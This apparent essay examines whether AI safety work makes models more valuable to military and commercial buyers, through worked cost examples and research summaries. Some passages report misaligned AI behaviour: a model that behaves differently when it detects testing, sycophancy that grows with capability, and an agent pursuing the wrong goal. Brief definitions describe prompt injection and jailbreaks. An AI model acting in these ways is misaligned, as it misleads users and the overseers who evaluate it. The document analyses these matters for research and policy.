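# Does AI safety research make models more valuable in high-stakes use? Hallucination, failure analysis and reliability as selling points to military, intelligence and civilian buyers

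## The claim, who makes it, and the four links it depends on

AI safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended, fail less harmfully or resist misuse. Some developers and commentators argue that it produces models that make things up less often, fail in foreseeable ways and hold up under attack. They say armed forces, intelligence agencies, hospitals and banks need these qualities before they trust a model with anything important. If they are right, safety research earns back at least part of what developers spend on it. Many people in industry and government have instead seen it mainly as taking up time and computing power that developers could have spent on a better product.

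The argument took its most concrete form in July 2025, when the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. In its announcement Anthropic wrote that "rigorous safety testing, collaborative governance development, and strict usage policies" made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. The company also pointed out that the data-analysis firm Palantir had built Claude into systems on classified networks, and that several agencies were using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work. Agencies were therefore already buying Claude, but the announcement contains no error rate and no comparison with a rival's model to support the word "uniquely".

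Anthropic's leaders had made milder versions of the case before. In June 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told an Amazon cloud-computing conference in Washington that the company worked hard on making models safe, reliable and less prone to making things up, and that he did not see this "as being in conflict with having the best model", CIO Dive reported. That is a weaker claim than saying safety work is a benefit. By December 2025 he was speaking of "synergies" between safety work and what companies want to buy, according to Kahn's magazine profile *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025). His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, put it most bluntly. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she told business students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Her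 reason was that most businesses are not looking for unsafe models. But they do not want slow or expensive models either, and the dispute is about what they will give up for safety.

The marketing goes further than the executives do. Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an undated sales sheet from the time of its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lists research on models that hide their aims or game their own performance measures, then promises customers fewer PR crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines. In it, a product manager at the software company GitLab praises Claude for avoiding unsafe or deceptive behaviour, and an executive at nCino, which makes banking software, praises both the safety policy and the performance. According to the sheet, Claude's handling of hallucinations and attacks also helped the delivery company DoorDash halve its development time.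 Anthropic chose these examples, and none includes an error rate for Claude or any alternative.

*Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic's page of company values, calls building reliable and secure systems a collective responsibility, "and the market agrees". Nearly the same sentence in a draft of the company's 2026 share prospectus ends with "the market will reward it", according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). The prospectus wording is a forecast rather than a statement of fact, and a company selling shares has good reason to be careful about that difference. Wang and Soni also report that the draft described Anthropic's safety efforts as "resource-intensive" and the returns on them as unclear.

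*Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025) makes the case from outside Anthropic and is aimed at policymakers. Rosenblatt writes for AE Studio, a firm that does alignment research (work on getting models to follow human intentions) and so has an interest in the answer. He compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. A group nicknamed the Fighter Mafia wanted a light, agile aircraft, and military leaders thought the idea naïve. The plane outperformed heavier ones, and air forces around the world bought it without accepting the theory behind it. Rosenblatt expects alignment to be adopted in the same way once it visibly improves performance, and he lists ten papers in which he thinks it already has.

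Two of the papers on the list look like ordinary work on making models more capable. One describes training models to criticise wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and the other describes having a model generate and recombine candidate plans. A third is about reducing the "alignment tax", the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. A method for limiting that loss is weak evidence that safety work brings a gain. Rosenblatt grants that not every technique will improve performance. He also wants the government to offer grants, computing credits or preferential contracts to firms that adopt alignment methods, so he evidently does not expect market demand alone to drive adoption yet.

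Dario Amodei has also said, however, that safety work makes business harder. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his remark on a February 2026 podcast that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and made things "even harder for ourselves" with its safety work. This can be consistent with what he told the conference in 2024, since a safer model may sell better even if making it safer delays releases and uses computing power. Daniela Amodei conceded to the students that it is uncomfortable to tell customers they must wait for a model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview, her brother said the company had held back the first Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that this had real commercial consequences. Safety work "pays for itself"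 only if it brings in at least as much money as these delays and the computing cost. Anthropic put about 6% of its AI research computing into safety work in one sample week of July 2026, according to Wang and Soni, but the draft prospectus gave no figure for spending on it.

These remarks shouldn't count for much as evidence, because a company can win customers by telling them that safety sells and look principled by telling a podcast audience that safety hurts business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the published prospectus tends to make Anthropic sound like a normal company and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

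Whether safety research makes models more valuable matters more now that Anthropic has public shareholders. The company raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November 2026, and legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) warned that commercial demands could impair its judgment on decisions such as delaying a risky model. Shareholders should want safety work to the extent that it sells models. Other safety work depends on the law and on the people in charge. Anthropic's spending on safety doesn't show that the work is profitable, because the company may fund research that never makes money. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

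### What the terms mean

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Its *capability* is how well it performs the tasks its users want done.

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a model a stack of reports and asks which squadron flies from a certain airfield, but the reports do not contain the answer. If the model names a squadron anyway, it has hallucinated, even if the name is correct, because nothing in the reports supports it. The better response is *abstention*, which means declining to answer because the model does not know.

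Abstention can make a model look worse on an ordinary test. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions properly. The first guesses at the other 30 and gets 5 right by luck, so it scores 75 but gives its user 25 false answers. The second says it does not know the other 30, so it scores 70 and gives no false answers. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does, and on a battlefield or a hospital ward it may do a great deal.

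*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. Formally, P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every level p. Calibration helps users decide which answers to check, but a model can be well calibrated without knowing much. A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless.

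*Reliability* is wider, covering consistent results on repeated runs, stability when conditions change, and failures that people can foresee. Failure analysis deals with the last of these. A *failure mode* is a specific, recurring way a system goes wrong, such as swapping day and month in foreign dates. If two models make the same number of mistakes but one makes nearly all of them on dates, its users can check the dates and trust most of the rest, while users of the other have to check everything.

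Opponents cause some failures deliberately. An *adversarial input* is material that an opponent has written or altered to make a model misbehave. A *prompt injection* is an adversarial input hidden in a document or web page that the model will read while working for someone else. For example, a captured file might contain a line of white text telling any AI system to report the depot as empty. Most commercial users encounter such attacks occasionally, but an army should assume that somebody is working on them full time.

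*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a training method, comes up throughout the debate. People rate a model's answers, usually by picking the better of two. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. This rewards answers that raters like, which are not always true. A fluent wrong answer can please a rater who has no time to check it.

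### Research, safeguards and usage policies

Anthropic lists safety testing and usage policies together in the sentence that calls Claude "uniquely suited" to national security, as if a buyer would want both for the same reason. People in this debate group three different things together, but a general might want one and object to the others.

Safety research is work such as finding out why models make things up or training them to admit ignorance. A *safeguard* is a trained refusal, filter or monitor that stops a model from giving certain kinds of help. Kahn describes one set at Anthropic, separate AI models that screen users' requests for attempts to get round the rules and check Claude's output. A *usage policy* is a contractual limit on what customers may do with a model, however the model behaves. Dario Amodei distinguished between the policy and the model's behaviour in 2024. There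 will always be a mismatch between what the policy says and what the model allows, he told the Washington audience, and Anthropic has outsiders test its models to find where the two differ.

Refusing because an answer is forbidden also affects the customer differently from abstaining because the answer is unknown. The two can look alike on the screen, but a refusal withholds something the customer wanted, while an abstention spares the customer a fabrication. Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations the example of a user who claims to be taking a virology class at Stanford and wants help making a particular plasmid, a small loop of DNA. The safeguard has to distinguish real students from impostors, and if it errs towards caution, an honest user loses an answer the model could have given. A military laboratory working on defences against biological weapons would run into this problem all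 the time.

The Pentagon came to regard Anthropic's usage policies as a reason not to buy. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the government broke with the company in February 2026 after Anthropic refused to allow all lawful uses, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was over contract terms, so it doesn't show what the Pentagon thought of Claude's error rate.

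In practice the three are hard to sell separately, because the same round of RLHF can teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. But a developer can at least tailor the package to the customer, as with special versions such as Claude Gov.

The claim also depends on what "safety" means. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers choose Claude because it does what they ask and rarely hallucinates, and Anthropic's executives treat that dependability as inseparable from safety. If every improvement in doing what the customer asks counts as safety, the claim is true by definition. It can be tested only if safety research means work done for the sake of safety, which may or may not help the product.

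### The four links

Taken that way, the claim is a chain:

1. Safety research yields techniques that developers can put into products.
2. Those techniques raise reliability beyond what larger or better-trained models bring anyway.
3. High-stakes users value that gain over speed, raw capability and freedom from limits.
4. The developer that did the research keeps the advantage.

Any one of the four links can fail while the others hold. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%.

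Evidence on whether the research yields anything usable comes from the history of particular techniques and from experiments that apply a technique and count the errors. RLHF is the obvious success. Rosenblatt recalls that researchers developed it to make models less toxic and dangerous, and that the leading labs adopted it mostly because it made models so much better at tasks and conversation. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a much weaker case. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had no commercial value for the first four years or so that Anthropic worked on it, and was only just starting to have some. The sales sheet, from roughly the same period, lists interpretability among the safety contributions that bring customers "tangible benefits".

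Whether the techniques add anything beyond general progress is harder to establish, because models have become more capable and more carefully trained at the same time. Amodei boasted in 2024 that Anthropic had built the most capable model without sacrificing safety. A customer who found that model dependable could not tell whether its capability or the safety work was responsible. The best evidence is a controlled experiment that tests the same model with and without the technique, on the same questions or against the same attacks. Comparisons between companies' models are weaker evidence, and close to useless unless they allow for differences in capability. Anthropic's own view makes the two harder to separate, because the company holds that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*.

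Evidence of what buyers value comes from surveys, procurement documents, budgets and the choices buyers make when they cannot have everything. Tests on military tasks also matter, since a gain in reliability that makes no difference to the job is worth nothing to the person doing it. Surveys are the weakest evidence, because people can say they care about safety without giving anything up for it. Kahn's profile has evidence in both directions, though none of the customers cited here was an army. An executive at the software company Salesforce said that customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude more secure. But Kahn himself thinks Claude won business customers largely by being better at their tasks, above all coding. Microsoft brought it into its office software because it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Rivals' models were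 considerably cheaper, and Kahn expected price to matter more as the gap in performance narrowed.

The last link, that the lead lasts, looks the weakest by Anthropic's own account. One could test it by tracking how soon rivals match the lead and whether customers keep paying extra. Amodei said that Anthropic published all its interpretability work so that others could benefit, and that when it adopted a policy tying stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities, other companies followed within months. He was proud of this, and the company's stated values include starting a "race to the top" on safety. If rivals join that race, the lead shrinks. Every major lab already uses RLHF, for example, so it no longer sets any of them apart. A developer might still keep its reputation, staff and unpublished know-how.

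If the first three links hold, the Pentagon gets a more reliable model whoever did the research, so safety research has made models more valuable. The fourth link is needed only for the stronger claim that the research repays the company that funds it, which a buyer has no reason to care about.

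## Theory: when safety work should raise a product's value

The value of a more reliable model depends on the cost of its mistakes and the cost of catching them. An example with invented numbers shows how the two interact.

### What reliability is worth to a buyer

Suppose an intelligence office asks a model 100 questions. The office gains 1 for each correct answer it uses and loses L for each wrong answer it acts on. L might be tiny for a routine memo and enormous for an air strike. An analyst can check an answer before the office uses it. Each check subtracts 0.4 and always catches a mistake. An unanswered question is worth 0.

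Model A answers all 100 questions, 90 correctly and 10 wrongly, with no warning signs on the wrong ones. Model B answers 81, of which 80 are right and 1 is wrong, and abstains on the other 19. If the office uses the answers unchecked, A yields 90 − 10L and B yields 80 − L. If it checks everything, A yields 90 − 40 = 50 and B yields 80 − 32.4 = 47.6. The office picks whichever way of working is better for each model:

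| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Best result with A | Best result with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 (unchecked) | 79.5 (unchecked) |
| 4 | 50 (either way) | 76 (unchecked) |
| 10 | 50 (checked) | 70 (unchecked) |
| 30 | 50 (checked) | 50 (unchecked) |
| 40 | 50 (checked) | 47.6 (checked) |

B is the better buy only when L is between about 1.1 and 30. Below 1.1, mistakes do so little harm that A's ten extra correct answers outweigh its nine extra wrong ones. Above 30, an office with A checks every answer and acts on no mistakes, and A is slightly better because it gets more questions right. B's lead is largest, at 26, when L is 4. Reliability adds the most value where errors are harmful but checking every answer would use up much of the model's value.

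Suppose B is the same underlying model as A but withholds the 19 answers it is least sure of, of which 10 are right and 9 are wrong. Withholding them makes sense once 9L exceeds 10, which gives the lower limit of 1.1 for L. A model C could instead give all 100 answers and mark those 19 as doubtful. Checking only the marked answers costs 7.6 and recovers the 10 correct ones, so C yields 82.4 − L, which is 2.4 more than B yields unchecked. An office that doesn't mind mistakes can ignore the marks, and one that can't tolerate any can check every answer, so C is never worth less than A. Calibration is therefore a better selling point than abstention, as long as the customer has someone to check the answers.

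No single penalty for wrong answers suits every customer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a family of models, each trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a different penalty for a wrong answer. Each model did best on tests whose penalty was close to the one used in its training. A hospital and an advertising agency should therefore want versions of the model trained with different penalties.

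If the cost of a check falls to 0.1, B is never the better buy, because checking all of A's answers costs so little. If decisions must be made within seconds and nobody can check anything, A is worthless once L passes 9, while B stays useful until L reaches 80.

The upper limit of 30 also depends on the checks being perfect. If checks miss one wrong answer in ten, an office that checks everything from A still acts on one mistake, so A yields 50 − L. B yields 80 − L without checking, so it stays ahead however high the stakes are. Tired analysts miss errors, so the case for reliability at very high stakes is probably stronger than the table suggests.

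Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, prove a more general version of this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Their example is an agent that has a customer's sixty-day-old address on file. The agent should use the address without checking for routine printed documents, but confirm it before shipping something valuable. As the consequences of an error get worse, the best choice can move from acting to checking and then to declining. When checks are fallible, there is always a level of stakes above which even a reassuring check would not justify acting, so the agent should decline without checking.

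They also tested this in a simulation with noisy checks and facts that no check could confirm. On their measure of harmful approvals, an agent scored 67% when it never checked and still scored 24% when it checked everything. Their own system, which chose checks according to the stakes, scored zero. It approved only 44% of the proposed actions, but it let all the safe ones through. The agent completed 74% of its tasks with this system, compared with 68% when it never checked and 75% when it checked everything.

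B also has to compete with more capable models. When L is 4, a rival that answers everything and gets 96 right is worth 80, against B's 76, so ordinary progress would wipe out B's advantage. When L is 20, the same rival is worth only 56, with every answer checked, and B is worth 60. High stakes make reliability harder to replace with raw capability. But the example only shows what reliability is worth, and B's reliability could have come from safety research or from ordinary product work.

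### Whether the alignment tax can be negative

The example also leaves out the cost of making B, including any alignment tax. The reference entry *Alignment Tax* treats a tax of zero as the best case.

Rosenblatt and others think the tax can fall below zero. Their main example is RLHF. Such a method is attractive because even a developer who cares nothing about safety would have to adopt it to keep up. They accept that a developer can always trade a little safety for a little performance, but they hope some methods improve the whole range of choices, so that a model can be both safer and more capable than any available before.

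One objection is that a raw language model is the wrong baseline for judging RLHF models. A raw model has only learned to predict text and may continue a question instead of answering it, so almost any training in following instructions makes it more useful. The fairer comparison is with a model trained by RLHF to be helpful and never to refuse, which many customers might prefer. On this view, RLHF combines instruction-following, which customers want, with refusals, which some of them resent, and the gain from following instructions hides how much the refusals reduce the model's value.

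A safety technique can improve a model and still impose a tax on the developer. It might raise performance by 2% when the same spending on larger training runs would have raised it by 5%. The claim that safety research pays for itself should therefore be tested against other uses of the same money, which is a much harder test to pass than showing that performance went up.

People also use "tax" both for how much safety work reduces a model's usefulness today and for how much harder it is to build a safe AI system than a dangerous one when the system is powerful enough to transform society. The first tax could be negative, with safety work making today's chatbots more useful, while the second stayed very high. A negative tax on current products helps the people who sell them, but it is little evidence that the harder problem is getting easier.

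Some critics go further and say that RLHF makes things worse, because it removes only the bad behaviour that people can recognise. Their opponents reply that a model that refuses to explain how to make anthrax is clearly better than one that doesn't. Both could be right. If training removes only the failures that a buyer would notice in a demonstration, buyers will pay more for the model than it is worth.

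*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by a researcher who worked on OpenAI's early RLHF models, divides the burden of aligning a model into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's RLHF version of GPT-3, the performance tax was negative for most uses, because most customers preferred it to raw models of similar size. But the researcher guesses that development cost 5–20% as much as GPT-3 itself, and the work took about nine months. So a method can improve performance and still add expense and delay, which fits Dario Amodei's complaints about how hard safety makes it to do business.

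The essay also argues that customers can easily switch between models accessed through a programming interface, so even a 10% loss in performance from safety work might drive many of them away in the long run. Its example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. The products differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence. It also concerns safeguards that blocked legitimate requests, and buyers who want reliability are not asking for such safeguards.

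Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the tax into a formula:

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, X is the computing power it devotes to safety, p is its system's performance, A and α describe how productive that computing power is, and θ is the tax. With X held fixed, doubling performance halves the odds of safety if θ is 1, makes no difference if θ is 0, and doubles the odds if θ is −1. Jensen and colleagues expect a low or negative θ where the market rewards only safe systems. Their example is self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that drove well but crashed.

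That is roughly what Anthropic's executives say about Claude and business customers. But s in the formula is about disasters that hurt everyone, and customers mostly pay to avoid accidents that hurt themselves. The argument fits self-driving cars unusually well because the buyer rides in the car and could be hurt in a crash.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

People mainly worried about catastrophe may not welcome a safety technique that also improves the product. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls such gains "capabilities externalities". A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if it goes wrong or somebody misuses it. Raising a model's safety score by making the whole model smarter therefore may not make anyone safer.

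Two of their examples are close to what companies sell as reliability. They divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and point out that raising accuracy means raising capability. They say training models on users' preferences also raises capability, because users prefer smarter models. They want researchers to measure general ability alongside safety, and to show that safety improved more than it would have from gains in general ability alone.

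This standard is in tension with selling safety work as a product benefit. Customers may be willing to pay for a safety technique because it made the model more capable, the side effect Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to avoid. Rosenblatt counts that effect as a benefit. They disagree mainly about whether faster progress in AI is dangerous, and less about what the techniques do.

Calibration partly avoids the conflict. Model C in the example has the same knowledge as model A and gets the same 90 questions right, but it is worth 28.4 more when L is 4, only because it marks its doubtful answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty because both can improve without a general gain in ability. A developer could meet their standard and still have something to sell. But accuracy also sells, and most customers will not care whether they are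 paying for accuracy or calibration.

They also answer the argument that a safety-minded organisation should race ahead so that it, rather than a careless one, builds the most powerful systems. They think it "highly dubious" that anyone can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if an organisation could, they are not convinced that racing would reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety research.

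### When safer technology leads to more risk

Better safety techniques also change what developers decide to build. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), illustrates this with a hypothetical. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

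Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model that Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built in 2022. Each developer in the model chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough moves the curve, so the developer can have more safety at the same performance or more performance at the same safety. A developer trying to beat its rivals will take some of the improvement as performance, and under strong competition it can take all of it that way. Economists call this *risk compensation*, as when a driver speeds up after putting on a seat belt.

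The result changes when developers are already pushing performance as far as they practically can. They have nothing to gain from taking more risk, so a safety improvement makes their systems safer. Safety research may therefore help most where developers are reckless. Among fairly careful developers, a small improvement may achieve nothing, and only a large one is sure to help. In rare cases a breakthrough can increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely because it requires two restrictive assumptions.

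The model also leaves out the possibility that safety work raises the limit on performance, as people who believe in a negative alignment tax say it can. If it does, even reckless developers can take more risks. Modeling Cooperation expects some risk compensation in that case, though less than among developers who start far from the limit.

Risk compensation can happen even without competition between labs. *Notes on risk compensation* analyses a single AI lab that wants a more capable system but also wants to survive. In a simple version, the chance of survival depends only on the ratio of capability to safety work, and the lab considers having no AI as bad as being wiped out. If safety work doubles, the lab doubles capability too, and the risk is unchanged. If the lab would rather live without AI than die, more safety work can increase the risk, because the lab may then take a gamble it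 would otherwise have refused. Similarly, if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

But flying later became much safer, because airlines had little to gain by giving up safety for something else. A passenger gains very little from a recklessly flown plane, perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket. Racing drivers gain a lot from going slightly faster, and studies of American stock-car racing found particularly strong risk compensation. AI developers look more like racing drivers as long as a more capable model wins customers. The essay makes no claim about how large the effect is in AI, and suggests only that RLHF may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would.

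Buyers can do the same thing. When L is 10, an office using model A checks every answer and acts on no mistakes. If it switches to B, it stops checking, gains 20 and acts on one mistake per 100 questions. The switch is sensible for the office, but it now acts on more mistakes even though B is more reliable. If each mistake also does more than 20 of harm to people whose losses the office doesn't count, such as civilians living near a target, the switch makes things worse overall.

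*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) varied the maximum risk faced by people playing an AI race game. Players' unsafe choices followed their position in the race, not the level of risk. This counts against the idea that danger makes developers careful. It also counts against risk compensation, because people who ignore the level of risk will not take more chances when it falls. Playing a game is very different from running an AI company, but the finding suggests that a developer's position in the race may affect its choices more than the safety of its technology does.

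Governments might try to change the race by favouring safer developers, as Rosenblatt proposes. In a model by Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy to one developer could make the risk of disaster arbitrarily low, because its rivals could no longer compete and it would have room to be careful. But subsidising a developer only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often increased the risk. Commercial success might have a similar effect to a subsidy, since a company whose reliable models sell well has more to spend. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economic model of the race to build artificial general intelligence, more resources per firm always bring it sooner, but whether they also make it riskier depends on the size of the market.

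### Trust as the limit on military use

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the best theoretical case for an armed force valuing alignment. It argues that, until recently, the main limit on military AI was that models weren't capable enough to analyse complicated intelligence or plan an operation, and that trust will become the main limit as models improve. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, supported the paper.

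Organisations now protect themselves by restricting what a system can see and do. An intelligence model gets limited data, a planning model has no authority to carry out its plans, and a model used for cyber operations runs in a sealed environment under human supervision. As models improve, these restrictions prevent more useful work. An armed force that trusted its system could lift the restrictions and gain an advantage over one that did not trust its own.

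The argument applies when nobody can check the answers. If L is 20, model A is then worthless. Halving its mistakes from ten to five doesn't help, because the 95 right answers gain 95 and the five mistakes lose 100. Model B is worth 60, even though it gets fewer questions right than either version of A. A buyer who can't check the answers should therefore pay for knowing when to trust them before paying for more right answers.

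CNAS means more by trust than a low error rate, though. A *misaligned* system pursues an objective other than the intended one. Making an unreliable targeting system more capable usually helps, but a system that has learned to pick the wrong kind of target finds more of them as it becomes more capable. Testing may not reveal the problem. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

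Another difficulty is that language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. On some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time, up from under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. A buyer who relies on good test results could therefore be paying for a model that behaves worse in actual use.

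Military work may also need an unusual kind of alignment. Developers often train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while armed forces need them to withhold secrets, deceive enemies and support authorized uses of force. A method that makes a model dependable for a bank might not do so for an army, so the Pentagon cannot assume it gets the full benefit of commercial safety research.

The Pentagon, however, said in its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS is forecasting what armed forces will need once models are good enough. A buyer can be slow to notice that its needs have changed, or may decide that an enemy with worse but faster systems is the greater danger.

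CNAS doubts that the market will supply enough alignment work, even if armed forces want it. Developers have a commercial reason to do the research, since poor alignment could limit how their products can be used. But they are competing for market share, and hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on visible signs of having the best model. That makes it hard to move scarce researchers and computing power to a problem that may appear later. CNAS therefore wants the government to fund basic alignment research.

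### Who keeps the gain

If one developer solves these problems and produces model B while everyone else still sells A, it could charge up to 26 more than its rivals at L = 4. Once a rival copies the method, competition pushes the extra charge towards zero and the buyer keeps the 26. This is roughly what happened with RLHF.

Labs may copy safety methods unevenly. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)*, an essay whose title refers to the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research. Cautious labs are more likely to adopt it because of their leaders' values. But reckless labs still have good reason to copy the methods that customers pay for, and to skip only those that cost money and win no business. A cautious lab should therefore lose its lead faster the more clearly a safety technique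 improves the product.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing labs, each of which speeds up partly to win a commercial prize. If every lab immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The same loss of advantage would discourage a lab from paying for safety research that it had to share. However, the model leaves customer services out of the labs' final payoffs, so it doesn't show what reliability would earn. Gan notes that real releases come late and leave some research private. A developer could profit during that delay.

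A developer could also keep private what a published paper leaves out. According to the OpenAI researcher's essay on alignment taxes, reusing data and code cut the time to produce a reasonably good RLHF model from nine months to about three. A rival starting with only the published method would have to collect its own human ratings and make its own mistakes. Most of the development cost also stays the same whatever the size of the model, which favours a company that can spread it over many sales. But the researcher warns that more capable models will eventually need different techniques, so a developer relying on its old data and code would lose its lead.

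Reputation might last longer, because buyers find reliability hard to see. CNAS says that outsiders struggle to judge whether a developer's alignment work is adequate. That difficulty favors a company that customers already trust over one that has done the work but can't prove it.

The example shows that a buyer will pay the full value of a reliable model only if someone can show that it is reliable. Suppose a buyer can't tell A from B and thinks each equally likely. At L = 4, an unlabelled model is worth 63 on average, halfway between A's 50 and B's 76, so B's developer loses half of B's advantage of 26. At L = 10, using the unlabelled model unchecked is worth 30 on average and checking everything is worth 48.8, so the buyer checks everything and B's developer gets nothing for B's reliability.

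A buyer can test for common mistakes cheaply. Checking 20 answers costs 8 and would find at least one mistake about 88% of the time with A and 22% with B. Rare failures take far more testing, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass every one. CNAS therefore wants independent evaluators, and technical ways for developers to prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets. It also advises agencies using AI in sensitive work to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one model's hidden flaw doesn't affect everything and each model can help to check the other. An agency that followed this advice would give even the most trustworthy developer only part of its business.

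## Comparisons across models and developers

Buyers who can't test every model themselves can turn to published comparisons. These comparisons also help test the second link in the argument for safety research, that it makes models more reliable than general progress alone would. If it does, the developers that do the most safety research should have more reliable models than equally capable rivals. Otherwise, reliability improves only because models become more capable, and customers can get it from any leading developer.

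### How much reliability comes with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety and capability scores across 26 chat models. The title means misrepresenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its truthfulness score rise along with all its other scores, and credit its safety team.

They first gave each model a single capability score based on its results on twelve standard benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then found the weighted sum of the twelve results that varied most across models, called the first principal component. A model's score is B · PC₁, where B is its row of rescaled results and PC₁ is the list of weights. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation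 in the results, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation ranges from −100%, when the order is reversed, to 100%, when it is the same. They treated anything below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability more strongly than that is hard to tell apart from a capability test. On every benchmark in the table, a higher score means better behaviour.

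| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and distractions | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG | Harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix | −28.4% |
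| Human jailbreaks | Harmful requests inside human-written tricks | −31.4% |
| TAP | Harmful requests that another model keeps rewording | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A buyer who picked the model with the best TruthfulQA score would mostly have been picking the most capable one. The scores had a correlation of 81.2% with capability and 83.1% with the computing power used in training. But a correlation of 81.2% accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in the rankings (0.812² ≈ 0.66), so two equally capable models could still differ a good deal in truthfulness. It also doesn't prove that capability made the models truthful, because developers with the most computing power may also have put the most effort into the later training that teaches a model how to answer. However, the correlation with capability was still 69.7% among models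 without that training, so much of it probably does come from capability.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, got worse as models became more capable. This is a serious fault in intelligence work, because if an analyst reveals which conclusion she favours, the model may repeat it as if it were independent support. In 2024, buyers could not have solved this problem by waiting for a more capable model, so a developer that trained its models not to be sycophantic would have had an additional selling point.

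More capable models did better on the older tests of adversarial inputs, which rely on typos, rewording and awkward examples. They were no better, and if anything slightly worse, at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts that users write to get past a model's safeguards and obtain forbidden help. Armies also worry about prompt injections, which make a model act against a user who has done nothing wrong.

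Whether calibration improves as models advance depends on how it is measured. Ren and colleagues compared two calibration measures with accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, rather than with the capability score. Improvement in the *Brier score* tracked accuracy closely (a 95.5% correlation), while improvement in RMS calibration error tracked it only weakly (20.1%).

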